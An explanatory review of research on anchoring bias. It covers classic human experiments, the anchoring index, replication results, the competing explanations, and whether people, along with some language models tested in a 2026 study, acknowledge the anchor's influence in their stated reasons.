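# Anchoring on irrelevant numbers in people and language models, and whether their stated reasons mention it

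## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the tendency to make a numerical estimate too close to a number seen shortly beforehand, called the anchor. Psychologists have found the effect in answers to general-knowledge questions, house valuations, forecasts and criminal sentencing. More recently, researchers have measured similar effects in language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. A further question, about self-knowledge, is whether people and models mention the anchor when they explain how they reached an estimate.

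The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. This is called the comparison question. Participants then estimated the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

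The 1974 paper describes an ordinary spin. Kahneman gave more detail in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in a passage that *The Irrationality of Price Anchoring* (2011) reproduces. The wheel was marked from 0 to 100 but could stop only at 10 or 65, and the participants, students at the University of Oregon, wrote the number down before answering. In the book, the second question asks for a best guess, whereas in the 1974 paper participants reach their estimate "by moving upward or downward from the given number". This difference matters a little because the 1974 instruction makes the wheel's number the starting point, which pushes participants toward it more strongly than most later experiments do.

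### With and without a comparison question

Chapman and Johnson (2000) note in their review, *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, that most anchoring experiments still ask participants a comparison question and then ask for an estimate. The comparison question ensures that participants attend to the anchor and compare it with the quantity they are about to estimate. It also makes the result harder to generalise, because outside a laboratory people are rarely asked to compare a random number with a quantity before estimating it.

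Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, therefore tested whether an anchor still affects estimates without that request. They told 116 students that they were taking part in a sort of quiz show. Students in the anchor groups drew a number from a bag, and it was always 1,930. Some then judged whether 1,930 was above or below the number of countries in the United Nations, while others compared it with the number of physicians and surgeons in the local phone book. All the students then estimated the number of countries, and those who had drawn 1,930 guessed higher than those who had drawn no number. Chapman and Johnson report that the effect was somewhat weaker after the phone-book question, though not by a statistically reliable amount.

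Wilson and colleagues named this effect basic anchoring, in which an uninformative number shifts an estimate even though nobody asked for a comparison between the two. It seems to require considerable attention to the number. In another of their experiments, five pages of calculations with large numbers raised a later estimate of cancer incidence, but a single page did not. Weaker exposure may have no effect. A comment on *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a 2008 paper by Critcher and Gilovich that reported anchoring on numbers merely present in the surroundings. A much larger replication of one of the paper's studies found no effect.

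### The anchoring index

A gap of 20 percentage points means little until one knows how far apart the anchors were. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced the usual way of putting the two together, the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36, so the medians were a little over a third as far apart as the numbers on the wheel. The index is 0 when both groups give the same median, and 1 when the medians are as far apart as the anchors, as would happen if everyone repeated the number they had seen. It is negative when estimates move away from the anchor.

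The index needs both a high anchor and a low one because a single anchored group can't show whether the anchor affected its estimates. If only the 65 group existed, its median of 45 might be what Oregon students believed anyway. When students are randomly assigned to two groups, their prior knowledge of Africa and the United Nations is roughly equal in both, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

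A third group that sees no anchor makes it possible to measure each anchor's effect separately, which the index alone does not do. Jacowitz and Kahneman called theirs the calibration group and also used it to choose the anchors, which they set at the 15th and 85th percentiles of its estimates. According to *What have I just done?*, the anchors for their question about the length of the Mississippi were 70 and 2,000 miles. The LessWrong post gives the median estimates as 800 miles with no anchor, 300 after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one, so the index is 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or about 0.62. Compared with the calibration group's median, the low anchor moved the estimate 500 of the 730 miles towards the anchor (about 68%), and the high anchor moved it 700 of 1,200 (about 58%).

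The mean index across all 15 of their quantities was 0.49, which Yasseri and Reher (2019) compare with their own figure in *Fooling with facts*. Such comparisons need some care because the index depends on which anchors the experimenter picked, and very extreme anchors move estimates by a smaller share of the distance. Chapman and Johnson describe anchors of up to 28 times a lottery's expected value, which still raised the prices people put on it, but proportionally less than milder anchors did.

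Quantities that span several orders of magnitude need a variant of the index. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, takes the natural logarithm of every estimate and anchor before subtracting, so the index compares ratios instead of differences. Jhang's anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, a factor of 2.25 apart. If a model's two estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, the index is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.25 = 0.5, whether the question is about the weight of a mouse or the population of a country.

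### Irrelevant and informative anchors

A high index does not by itself show a mistake. Wilson and colleagues discuss an experiment by Northcraft and Neale, who gave estate agents a packet of information about a house and varied the listing price in it. Agents who saw a lower price valued the house lower. But sellers do not choose listing prices at random, so the price is evidence of the house's value. This makes it an informative anchor, a number that a reasonable judge might use. The wheel's number carries no information about the United Nations, so it is an irrelevant anchor and should not influence estimates at all.

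Chapman and Johnson restrict their review largely to uninformative anchors, both for this reason and because listeners normally assume that what a speaker mentions is relevant. A participant who hears the question "Is it more or less than 65 per cent?" may reasonably infer that the experimenter picked 65 because it is near the truth. Taking the number from a wheel or from the participant's own phone number is meant to prevent this inference.

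Experiments with informative anchors can still reveal errors, but the experimenter needs a different way to detect them. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The first few multiplications are good evidence about the result, so the error is visible only because the order of the factors shouldn't affect the estimate.

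Without a check of that kind, researchers cannot tell good use of evidence from overuse. Yasseri and Reher ran their experiment inside a mobile game whose players predict things like flight times and share prices. A player forecasting Tesla's share price could unlock a true hint, either the previous Tuesday's low of 326.00 dollars or that day's high of 343.55 dollars. The mean index over their questions was 0.61, above the 0.49 found in 1995, and they attributed its size partly to the relevance of the hints. Some of that 0.61 surely reflects sensible forecasting, but we cannot tell how much from this design. The effect was stronger when the hint was an invented prediction from a member of the game's staff, and they suggested testing identical numbers with different sources attached.

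Jhang ran a test of this sort on language models. Each of 50 factual questions came with a pair of numbers, described in one version as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and in the other as coming from a reliable reference source. The index for the reference numbers minus the index for the random numbers measures how much a model distinguishes between the two. When the models gave a single direct answer, the index for the random numbers covered nearly the whole scale, from about 0.04 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Jhang points out that a low index for the reference numbers would not be a failing, because a model that knows the answer has good reason to ignore a source that is off by half.

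### How large and how reliable the effect is

The largest test of the ordinary anchoring effect is the "Many Labs" project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), which repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. It used four of the questions from the 1995 study. On every question, in every sample, the high anchor produced significantly higher estimates than the low one. Two of the project's other findings did not replicate at all.

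The table gives the mean estimates, an anchoring index calculated from those means (not from medians), and Cohen's *d*. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means divided by the spread of the individual estimates.

| Quantity | Low and high anchor | Mean estimate after each | Index on means | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
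| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

Psychologists conventionally consider a *d* of 0.8 large. The values here are far higher, partly because people within each group gave fairly similar answers, so the index better measures how far the estimates moved.

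Klein and colleagues, however, dropped the comparison question and presented the anchor as a fact. Participants were told, for example, that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, or that it is lower than 45,500 feet. These anchors are informative because they are true bounds. The LessWrong post argues that people were updating sensibly on what looked like a hint. It notes that estimates shifted most for births, about which most people know very little, and least for the distance across the country. Many Labs establishes that numbers like these move estimates, but not whether the movement is an error.

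The evidence is more mixed for numbers that are plainly random. The post reviews a series of studies that began in 2003, when Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number for various goods, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with higher digits named higher prices. A close replication in 2010 got similar results. Two others, in 2012 and 2020, generated the anchor by a visibly random method and found no anchoring effect. Both asked for selling prices, so they are weaker evidence against anchoring in estimates of fact, like the one in the wheel experiment. A commenter on the post adds that the statistician Andrew Gelman has generally seen the expected shift when repeating the United Nations question in class with a computer-generated random number.

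Some participants may treat even random digits as a clue. In one experiment by Chapman and Johnson, about a third of participants said the anchor was informative. The anchor affected such people more than others in one of Chapman and Johnson's studies and less in another. In both studies, people who called the anchor uninformative still moved towards it.

### Kinds of stated reason

An anchoring index is calculated from estimates alone. Statements that people and models make about those estimates are separate evidence, and how the researcher obtained them matters.

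A spontaneous explanation answers an open question, such as "How did you arrive at 45 per cent?", that contains no hint about the wheel. To get an influence rating, the researcher names the anchor and asks how far, on a scale, it changed the estimate. When Wilson and colleagues asked their participants about the anchor's influence, most denied any. Only the open question can show whether a person would mention the anchor unprompted, since the researcher has already mentioned it when asking for a rating. But when someone leaves the anchor out of their explanation, it is hard to tell whether they didn't notice any influence or noticed it and thought it a poor reason to give.

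Language models can also write a reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working towards its answer. A model generates each word based on all the text before it, so anything in the trace can change the estimate that follows. A researcher can instead ask the model for its reasons afterwards. The estimate is fixed by then, so the reply can only be an account of it, which the model generates from text that includes the question, the anchor and its own answer. The word "rationale" covers both kinds of text.

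In any of these forms, a speaker can mention the anchor without crediting it with moving the estimate. Here are three invented replies from people who saw the wheel stop at 65. The first person says, "Sixty-five is clearly too high. Africa has fifty-odd countries and the UN has just under two hundred members, so I'd say 45." This speaker mentions the anchor only to reject it, and the arithmetic points to a figure below 30, so it does not account for the 45. The second says, "I had about 30 in mind, but with 65 in front of me I drifted up to 45." This speaker credits the anchor. The third says, "The wheel is random, so I ignored the 65," which mentions the anchor but explicitly denies that it affected the estimate. A method that only searches explanations for the number will count all three replies alike.

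Such statements are harder to check in people than in models. Each participant saw only one position of the wheel, so nobody knows what that person would have answered after seeing the other. A participant who denies any influence may be right, even in a group whose index is 0.36. We can conclude that some denials are wrong only if nearly everyone denies being influenced and the groups still differ. With a model, a researcher can ask the same question again in a fresh context with the other number, and Jhang computes the index for each question this way. Answers can vary between runs of an identical prompt, so a single pair of runs proves little, but repeated runs let the researcher compare a model's rationale for a particular estimate with its answers when the anchor changes.

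## Why an irrelevant number moves a person's estimate

Psychologists agree far more on whether anchoring exists than on what causes it. The six explanations below all apply to the same case, in which a participant sees the wheel of fortune stop at 65, answers the comparison question about African countries in the United Nations, and then estimates 45 per cent. They differ on how the participant gets from the number to the estimate, and therefore on what the participant could truthfully describe afterwards.

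### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and do not move far enough. A participant given 65 decides that it is too high and tries lower figures until one seems acceptable. Suppose anything between 25 and 45 per cent seems acceptable. Someone coming down from 65 stops at 45, and someone working up from 10 stops at 25. Their estimates differ by 20 points even though they have the same beliefs about Africa.

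This account works best for anchors that people think of themselves. Asked when George Washington became president, a person may recall that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776, know that the answer must be later, and count upwards. Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, had participants nod or shake their heads while they answered. Nodding was meant to make people readier to accept a value, and with self-generated anchors, those who nodded stopped closer to the anchor. Head movements made no difference when the experimenter supplied the number, as with the wheel. The replication archive FORRT lists two attempts to repeat the pair's 2006 follow-up on self-generated anchors, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*. One failed and the other had mixed results.

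There are two older objections to the idea that people adjust from supplied anchors. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), pointed out that plausible anchors affect estimates even though they give people no reason to adjust. The other objection is that prizes for accuracy usually fail to reduce the effect, although they ought to make people adjust for longer.

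Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) answered the objection about prizes in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*. Their example is estimating the number of hairs on a buffalo after seeing the number 500,000. You might guess 520,000 without being confident that the answer is above 500,000. If someone then offers you money for accuracy, you may well worry that you adjusted in the wrong direction and move back towards the anchor. In their experiments, motivation increased the distance between anchor and estimate when participants were certain which way to adjust, but not when they were uncertain. This held for both supplied and self-generated anchors, so adjustment again became a candidate explanation for the wheel result.

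*The Role of Context-Driven Response Bias on the Standard Anchoring Effect* (Tam, 2014) proposes a variant explanation, in which people who cannot tell whether the true value is above or below the anchor guess a side and then give an estimate on that side. Tam mixed the target questions with filler questions whose anchors were mostly too high or mostly too low. Participants who had said "greater" less often on the fillers said it more often on the target questions, as if to even out their answers. An answer to a comparison question may therefore not reflect a belief about the quantity.

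### A test with time limits

If people move away from the anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which reports four studies with 898 people in total. They registered the analyses before collecting the data.

In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints that each was longer or shorter than some figure. Half had about two minutes for 30 rivers, and the others had no time limit. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In another study, 368 people answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, taking about 4 seconds per question under time pressure and 10 seconds without it. The anchoring effect was again no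 stronger under pressure.

The other two studies are poorer tests because neither showed the usual anchoring effect. In one, participants marked distances between cities on a line, and raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. In the other, they chose between two possible answers, and the anchor had no reliable effect. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09.

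Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust in a single direction away from the anchor. They suggest that people may instead go too far and come back, so more time would not necessarily take them further from the anchor. The data would also fit if hurried participants took the same steps faster, or if the whole adjustment takes less than a second. The results are good evidence against a one-way adjustment that takes several seconds, but they do not rule out adjustment altogether.

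### Adjustment cut short because thinking is costly

In another version of adjustment, people stop when the likely improvement no longer justifies the effort. The participant has come down from 65 to 45 and suspects that the true figure is lower still, but stops because another step would take time and attention and would probably improve the estimate only a little. On this view, the remaining error is reasonable given the effort saved, and people should stay closer to the anchor when their time is more valuable.

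According to Röseler and colleagues, Lieder and colleagues found this pattern in 2018, when people relied more on the anchor if they were charged for time. But the task was so unlike a normal anchoring experiment that Röseler and colleagues doubt that the effect was anchoring. Their own results with time limits also fit this explanation poorly, although a deadline is not quite the same as a charge for every second, which lets people decide when to stop.

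People may also stop adjusting early to avoid an extreme judgment. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that people avoid such judgments when they are uncertain, so they might hesitate to move far from the anchor even if doing so took no effort.

### Selective accessibility

Strack and Mussweiler attribute the effect to the comparison question. To decide whether the percentage is higher or lower than 65, the participant considers whether it might actually be 65, which brings to mind facts that fit that number. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's chapter *Anchoring effect* gives two examples, that Africa is a huge continent and that it has more nations than one can keep in mind. Even if the participant answers "lower", those facts are still the easiest to recall at the second question, and they point to a high estimate. An anchor of 10 would have brought different facts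 to mind. In this explanation, the participant doesn't need to use 65 as a starting point for the estimate.

The chapter describes an experiment in which Mussweiler and Strack tested this directly. Some participants said whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, and others whether it cost more or less than 20,000. They then had to recognise words as quickly as possible. Those who had seen the high anchor were faster than the others at words linked to expensive cars, such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and slower at words linked to cheap cars, such as "VW". The anchor seemed to have changed which knowledge about cars came to mind easily, before anyone estimated a price.

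Response times in the 1997 paper also support the explanation based on recalled facts. Participants took longer to compare a quantity with a plausible anchor than with an absurd one, then estimated it faster, as if they had already done some of the thinking. But the absurd anchors moved estimates at least as much as the plausible ones. Participants could reject absurd anchors without thinking much about the quantity, so recalled facts are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

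More recent tests of the selective accessibility theory have had mixed results. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) reported that anchoring disappeared when the comparison brought up the same information that the estimate would have brought up, as the theory predicts. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran five experiments for *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* and found no sign of the proposed mechanism in any of them. Bahník later asked people to name an example from a category after comparing it with an anchor, and found that the anchor did not activate examples associated with its value (*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*).

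Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. That is probably too strong, because Harris and colleagues also argued that some of the earlier tests had a weak basis in the theory. Failing to find a result is weak evidence against a theory that does not clearly predict it. But the failures do mean that some of the original support was weaker than it looked.

### Numeric priming

A simpler possibility is that the number stays active in memory. After reading 65, the participant thinks first of 65 and nearby numbers when choosing a percentage. This explanation doesn't require the participant to recall facts about Africa or to be asked a comparison question.

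Basic anchoring is the main support for this idea. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, pages of large numbers raised participants' cancer estimates, and it is hard to see which facts about cancer those numbers could have brought to mind.

If numeric priming explains anchoring, a number should affect estimates whatever it refers to. An experiment by Strack and Mussweiler suggests that what it refers to matters. They asked 32 students whether a landmark, such as the Brandenburg Gate, was taller or shorter than a given figure. Some students then estimated its height, and others its width. The gap between the high and low anchor groups was 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension and only 0.24 when the dimension changed. However, each group had just eight students, and a later, larger experiment by Frederick and Mochon found that an anchor for one dimension affected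 estimates of another.

Harris and Speekenbrink (2016) provide stronger evidence in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*. They asked people to estimate an elephant's weight in tons, say whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant, and then estimate the giraffe's weight in pounds. The median guess for the elephant was 3 tons. The mean estimate for the giraffe was 1,588 pounds, compared with 1,131 pounds among people who had not considered an elephant. If the bare number mattered, the 3 should have lowered the giraffe estimate.

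Priming also ought to fade quickly, since people encounter new numbers all day, but Mussweiler and colleagues cite an anchoring effect that was still present a week later. They give priming a smaller role, in which a person chooses to compare the quantity with a number that happens to be in mind. That would explain how basic anchoring begins, but selective accessibility would still account for most of the anchoring effect.

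### Distortion of the response scale

Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that the anchor changes how large other numbers seem, without changing what the person believes about the quantity. Suppose a participant has a vague impression that African countries make up a sizeable minority of the United Nations, and would normally express this as 35 per cent. If the anchor is 65, 35 seems small by comparison, so the participant says 45 to convey the same impression. If the anchor is 10, 35 seems large, so the participant says 25.

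If this is right, the units should matter. Frederick and Mochon found that people gave higher estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds if they had first estimated a blue whale's weight in pounds, but not if they had estimated the whale's weight in tons. Both groups presumably thought of the whale in much the same way, so a change in how people pictured the giraffe would not explain the difference. Harris and Speekenbrink found the same pattern with an elephant. The mean estimate for the giraffe was 1,488 pounds when people had first estimated the elephant's weight in pounds, 1,065 pounds when they had estimated it in tons, and 1,131 pounds when they had not been asked about an elephant.

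The 1,588 pounds in their other group is also a problem for scale distortion, because adding a comparison question produced anchoring across units. Participants might have converted tons to pounds, so Harris and Speekenbrink also tested a case with no simple conversion. People estimated a wolf's weight, said whether a giraffe was heavier, and then estimated the giraffe's height. Their mean was 16.5 feet, against 19.8 feet in a group that had not thought about a wolf. It is not obvious why a distorted sense of pounds should affect an answer in feet.

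That result did not clearly replicate with random numbers. When the weight came from spinning digits instead of a wolf, the mean height estimate was 15.3 feet after a low number and 15.7 feet after a high one, which was not a reliable difference. The group that saw no number averaged 17.1 feet. The evidence against scale distortion therefore comes mainly from comparisons between real animals, and the theory remains a reasonable explanation of the wheel result, where the anchor and the answer are both percentages.

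### Inference from the question

The last explanation is that the participant takes the 65 as a hint from the experimenter and answers near it. Anchoring of this kind would be a sensible use of what other people say.

Mussweiler and colleagues accept that inferences about the questioner may well explain why listing prices influenced Northcraft and Neale's estate agents. But we can't tell from that experiment how much of the influence came from those inferences, because a listing price is useful evidence whoever mentions it.

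The effect of absurd anchors is harder to explain this way. Strack and Mussweiler told participants that the anchors were random, and asked some of them whether Gandhi lived to be more or less than 140, or whether the river Elbe is longer or shorter than 45,000 km. Estimates still moved towards these numbers, though nobody could take them for helpful hints. Inference may still contribute to the effect in some experiments with random draws, since some of Chapman and Johnson's participants called even those anchors informative.

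### What a person could report

The table gives an invented answer to "How did you arrive at 45 per cent?" for each explanation. Each answer is what an honest participant might say if that explanation were true and they could describe whatever had passed through their mind.

| Explanation | Does it fit a random anchor? | Possible honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Yes, if the person starts from the number anyway | "I began at 65 and came down until it seemed reasonable." |
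| Costly thinking | Yes, on the same condition | "I came down from 65 and stopped when it wasn't worth more thought." |
| Selective accessibility | Yes, once the person has compared it with the quantity | "Africa is huge and has a great many countries." |
| Numeric priming | Yes, even without a comparison | "It just came to mind." |
| Scale distortion | Yes, if the number is on the same scale as the answer | "It's a sizeable minority, and 45 sounded right." |
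| Inference from the question | Only if the person thinks the number carries information | "You asked about 65, so I assumed it was close." |

Someone who adjusted deliberately from the anchor, or who took it as a hint, could mention it when explaining their estimate. Under selective accessibility, a participant could sincerely leave the anchor out. Africa is huge, and the participant did rely on that fact, but they can't observe that a 10 on the wheel would have made them think of something else. Under priming or scale distortion, people have even less to describe, because neither process need involve a step they notice.

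In Epley and Gilovich's 2001 experiments, participants' verbal reports referred to adjustment when they had generated the anchor themselves, but not when the experimenter had provided it. The simplest explanation is that people do not adjust from provided anchors, but they might also adjust without noticing and so not mention it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people are sometimes unaware that something has affected their response.

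Reports of adjustment should also be treated with caution. Röseler and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which participants recorded every step they took from an anchor. One used a price negotiation, where people normally move gradually from an opening figure. In the other, participants were told to adjust in one direction. These studies show that people can report steps when a task calls for them, but not that they take the same steps when they just answer a question.

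Simmons and colleagues point out that selective accessibility and adjustment are compatible and could both contribute to the same estimate. An honest report of one process therefore doesn't rule out the other. For example, a participant who cites the size of Africa to explain an estimate of 45 per cent may also have adjusted down from the anchor of 65.

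## What people say when asked whether the number influenced them

When Wilson and colleagues asked students in their basic anchoring experiments to rate how much the number had influenced them, most denied that it had affected them. It is harder to establish whether those students were mistaken than it appears from the group averages.

### Who the number affected

Denials are more likely to be true among people the anchor did not affect, and Wilson and colleagues found such a group in their quiz-show experiment. Students estimated the number of countries in the United Nations, then rated how much they knew about it. Drawing the number 1,930 raised estimates only among those who rated their knowledge low. The others gave fairly accurate answers whether or not they had drawn a number (the correct figure was then 159).

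Among the less knowledgeable students, the effect size was *r* = 0.37 after a comparison with the United Nations and 0.25 after a comparison with the phone book. Here *r* is the correlation between seeing the anchor and giving a higher estimate, and psychologists usually call 0.1 small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 large. The students rated their knowledge last, which is a weakness because giving a wild estimate might have led some of them to rate themselves as ignorant.

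Other evidence on whether knowledge reduces anchoring is mixed. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint that combines 2,603 effect sizes, lists knowledge among the factors associated with weaker anchoring. *What have I just done?* describes a study in which Germans were more susceptible to anchors when judging prices in euros before their country adopted the currency, and more susceptible when judging prices in marks several months afterwards. But the same paper cites studies in which estate agents, judges and doctors anchored in their own fields.

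Its own experiments concern what people have just done, which they might be expected to know very well. In one, 109 people each solved 22 easy sums correctly and then estimated how many they had got right. Those who first considered whether the number was more or less than 33 gave a mean estimate of 29.2, compared with 16.5 after an anchor of 11 and 15.9 with no anchor. A smaller difference remained when the low anchor was a negative number, which can't have been a useful hint. Influence ratings also depend on people's memory of what they did a moment earlier, so these results are a reason not to take the ratings at face value.

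### How much attention the number needs

In their next experiment, with 549 students, Wilson and colleagues asked for ratings of how much a number had influenced the students' answers. Each questionnaire had an adhesive note with an identification number between 1928 and 1935, which the experimenters said was randomly chosen. The students copied the number down and then checked some property of it, supposedly to find out which questions to answer later.

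Different groups of students checked different properties of the number: whether its ink was red or blue, whether it had four digits, whether it was above 100, or whether it was above a nearby figure (1920 or 1940). Another group was asked whether it was above or below the number of physicians in the local Yellow Pages. Everyone, including a control group that had seen no number, then estimated the number of physicians.

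Estimates were generally higher when the task required more attention to the number, with effect sizes of 0.16 for checking the ink, 0.29 for comparing the number with 1920 or 1940, and 0.48 for the comparison question. But students who only looked at the colour of the ink gave reliably higher estimates than the control group, while those who counted the digits did not. The four groups without a comparison question also did not differ reliably from each other, so much of the trend comes from the group that was asked one, which was not a test of basic anchoring.

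The third experiment presented the numbers as part of an unrelated study. Students filled in a "handwriting analysis survey", then a health questionnaire that appeared to come from the medical school. In the survey, one group wrote 35 numbers, each around 4,500, over five pages, either copying them or working them out by counting up or down. Another group wrote words for four pages and seven numbers on the last. The students then estimated how many current students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. Five pages of numbers raised the estimates, whether students copied the numbers or worked them out, but one page did not.

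The effect of five pages was fairly small (*r* = 0.19). Wilson and colleagues suggest that the separation between the two surveys made the numbers less likely to come to mind. This might explain why copying seven numbers had no effect here, when a single glance at an identification number had one in the previous experiment. They call this explanation speculative.

### What the students reported

In both experiments, the students rated how much writing down the numbers had influenced their own answer and other people's. The scale ran from 1 ("decreased it a great deal") to 9 ("increased it a great deal"), with 5 meaning no effect.

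In the physicians experiment, 79% of those who had seen a number circled 5 for themselves. Yet they gave a mean estimate of 322 physicians, compared with 221 in the control group. In the cancer experiment, 86% circled 5. Among them, those who had written five pages of numbers gave a mean estimate of 3,110 cases, compared with 1,402 for those who had written one page. Wilson and colleagues concluded that most people were unaware of the anchor's effect, although they allowed that some students in the physicians experiment might have been aware of it.

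Students also thought the numbers had influenced other people more than themselves. The mean ratings were 5.22 for themselves and 5.43 for others in the physicians experiment, and 5.15 and 5.74 in the cancer experiment. These differences are statistically reliable, and they fit a wider finding that people think their own judgments are less biased than other people's. But 5.43 is still very close to "no effect", so in the physicians experiment, at least, the students seem to have believed mainly that identification numbers don't influence anyone much, and only slightly that they were less easily influenced than others.

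The share of people who deny any influence varies. In a later experiment in the same paper, where everyone could win a prize for accuracy, only 5 of the 22 people who saw an anchor said it had no effect.

### Whether the denials were wrong

The 101-physician gap between the students who denied any influence and the control group is an average. It would be the same if the anchor had raised each of those students' estimates by about 100 physicians, or if it had raised a quarter of the estimates by about 400 and left the rest unchanged. In the second case, three-quarters of the denials would be true. We can't tell from the two means which case is closer to what happened.

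The comparison also has a selection problem. Students were randomly assigned to see a number or not, but they chose whether to circle 5 after seeing the number and giving their estimate. The anchored students who circled 5 are therefore compared with the whole control group, which includes people who would have admitted an influence if they had seen an anchor. Perhaps the people who deny being influenced would have given higher estimates even without seeing a number.

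A worst-case assumption limits how much this could matter. Because students were assigned at random, the anchored students would probably also have averaged about 221 if they had seen no number. Suppose the 21% who did not circle 5 would all have guessed zero physicians, the lowest possible answer. The other 79% would then have averaged 221 ÷ 0.79, or about 280. They actually averaged 322, so even this worst case leaves a gap of about 42, although a gap that small might be due to chance. Under any realistic assumption, selection explains less of the difference, and it may even have hidden some of it. If students with high estimates were more likely to admit an influence, removing them lowered the average of those who remained.

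A more serious problem is that the 79% come from all the anchored groups, including the students who answered the comparison question, who showed by far the largest effect. Some of the 101-physician gap presumably comes from them, so the gap is weaker evidence about people who only copied a number down or looked at its ink.

The wording of the rating also matters, because the students rated the influence of *writing down* the number. A student who remembered comparing 1,930 with the number of physicians, and then choosing a much lower figure, could reasonably answer that writing it down had no effect. A student who had no idea would probably mark the middle of the scale. A 5 could therefore mean either "I noticed no effect" or "I am confident that there was no effect."

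Some of the students who denied an influence were very likely wrong, since the difference holds up against the obvious objections. The data do not support the claim that most of them were wrong.

### Awareness or a guess from the answer

In the physicians experiment, students who gave higher estimates also reported more upward influence from the number, with a correlation of 0.30. In the cancer experiment, the correlation was 0.21. These correlations could mean that people are somewhat aware of being anchored. But as Wilson and colleagues note, they could also mean that people looked at their own answer, thought it seemed high, and inferred that the number must have raised it.

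Two hypothetical students, Ann and Ben, would have guessed 600 and 100 physicians without an anchor. After seeing the number 1,930, Ann says 620 and Ben says 300. If people can tell how far an anchor moved them, Ben should report more influence, because his answer moved by 200 and Ann's by only 20. If they guess from their final answers, Ann should report more, because 620 is closer to 1,930. The experimenters saw only the answers people gave after the anchor, so they could not separate the two explanations.

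Lewinson and Katz (2020), in *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, report results that seem to suggest people are aware of the number's influence. Online participants read about Steve, a man with chronic leg pain after a car crash, and rated his pain from 0 to 10. Before rating it, some spun a virtual wheel that always stopped at 8, or one that always stopped at 2, and answered a comparison question about the number. Others spun a wheel of letters. A final group first rated the pain without a wheel, then reread the story, spun an 8 and rated it again. All participants said whether the wheel had influenced their rating. The analysis covered 385 people.

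| Wheel | Median pain rating | Said the wheel had influenced them |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at 8 | 8 | 35% |
| Stopped at 2 | 6 | 20% |
| Letters | 7 | 17% |
| None at first, then 8 | 7 before and 7 after | 22% |

The wheel clearly affected the ratings, but most people denied that it had. Among people who said it had influenced them, ratings differed reliably between the groups, with a median of 8 after the high number and 6 after the low one. Among people who said it had not, the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Lewinson and Katz concluded, contrary to Wilson and colleagues, that anchoring had occurred only in people who believed it had.

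That conclusion is too strong. A *p*-value of 0.07 is poor evidence that an effect is absent, and a significant result in one subgroup but not another doesn't show that the subgroups differ.

The pattern could also have come from sorting people by their answer to the influence question. Suppose the wheel affected no one, and people said yes only when their rating happened to match it. Everyone who said yes would then have rated the pain 8 after an 8 and 2 after a 2, a difference of six points without any anchoring. The data fit a weaker version of this. After the wheel stopped at 8, 40 of 102 people rated the pain 8, so many of them could see a match. After it stopped at 2, only three people rated the pain 2, and fewer people reported an influence. Lewinson and Katz mention that participants may have inferred the influence from their ratings.

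Some of the admissions may have been false. About one person in six said that the letter wheel had influenced them, even though a letter is not a plausible pain score. Lewinson and Katz think these participants may have assumed the wheel must matter because the researchers kept asking about it. If a similar share of the people who saw an 8 said yes for this reason, they would account for nearly half of the admissions in that group.

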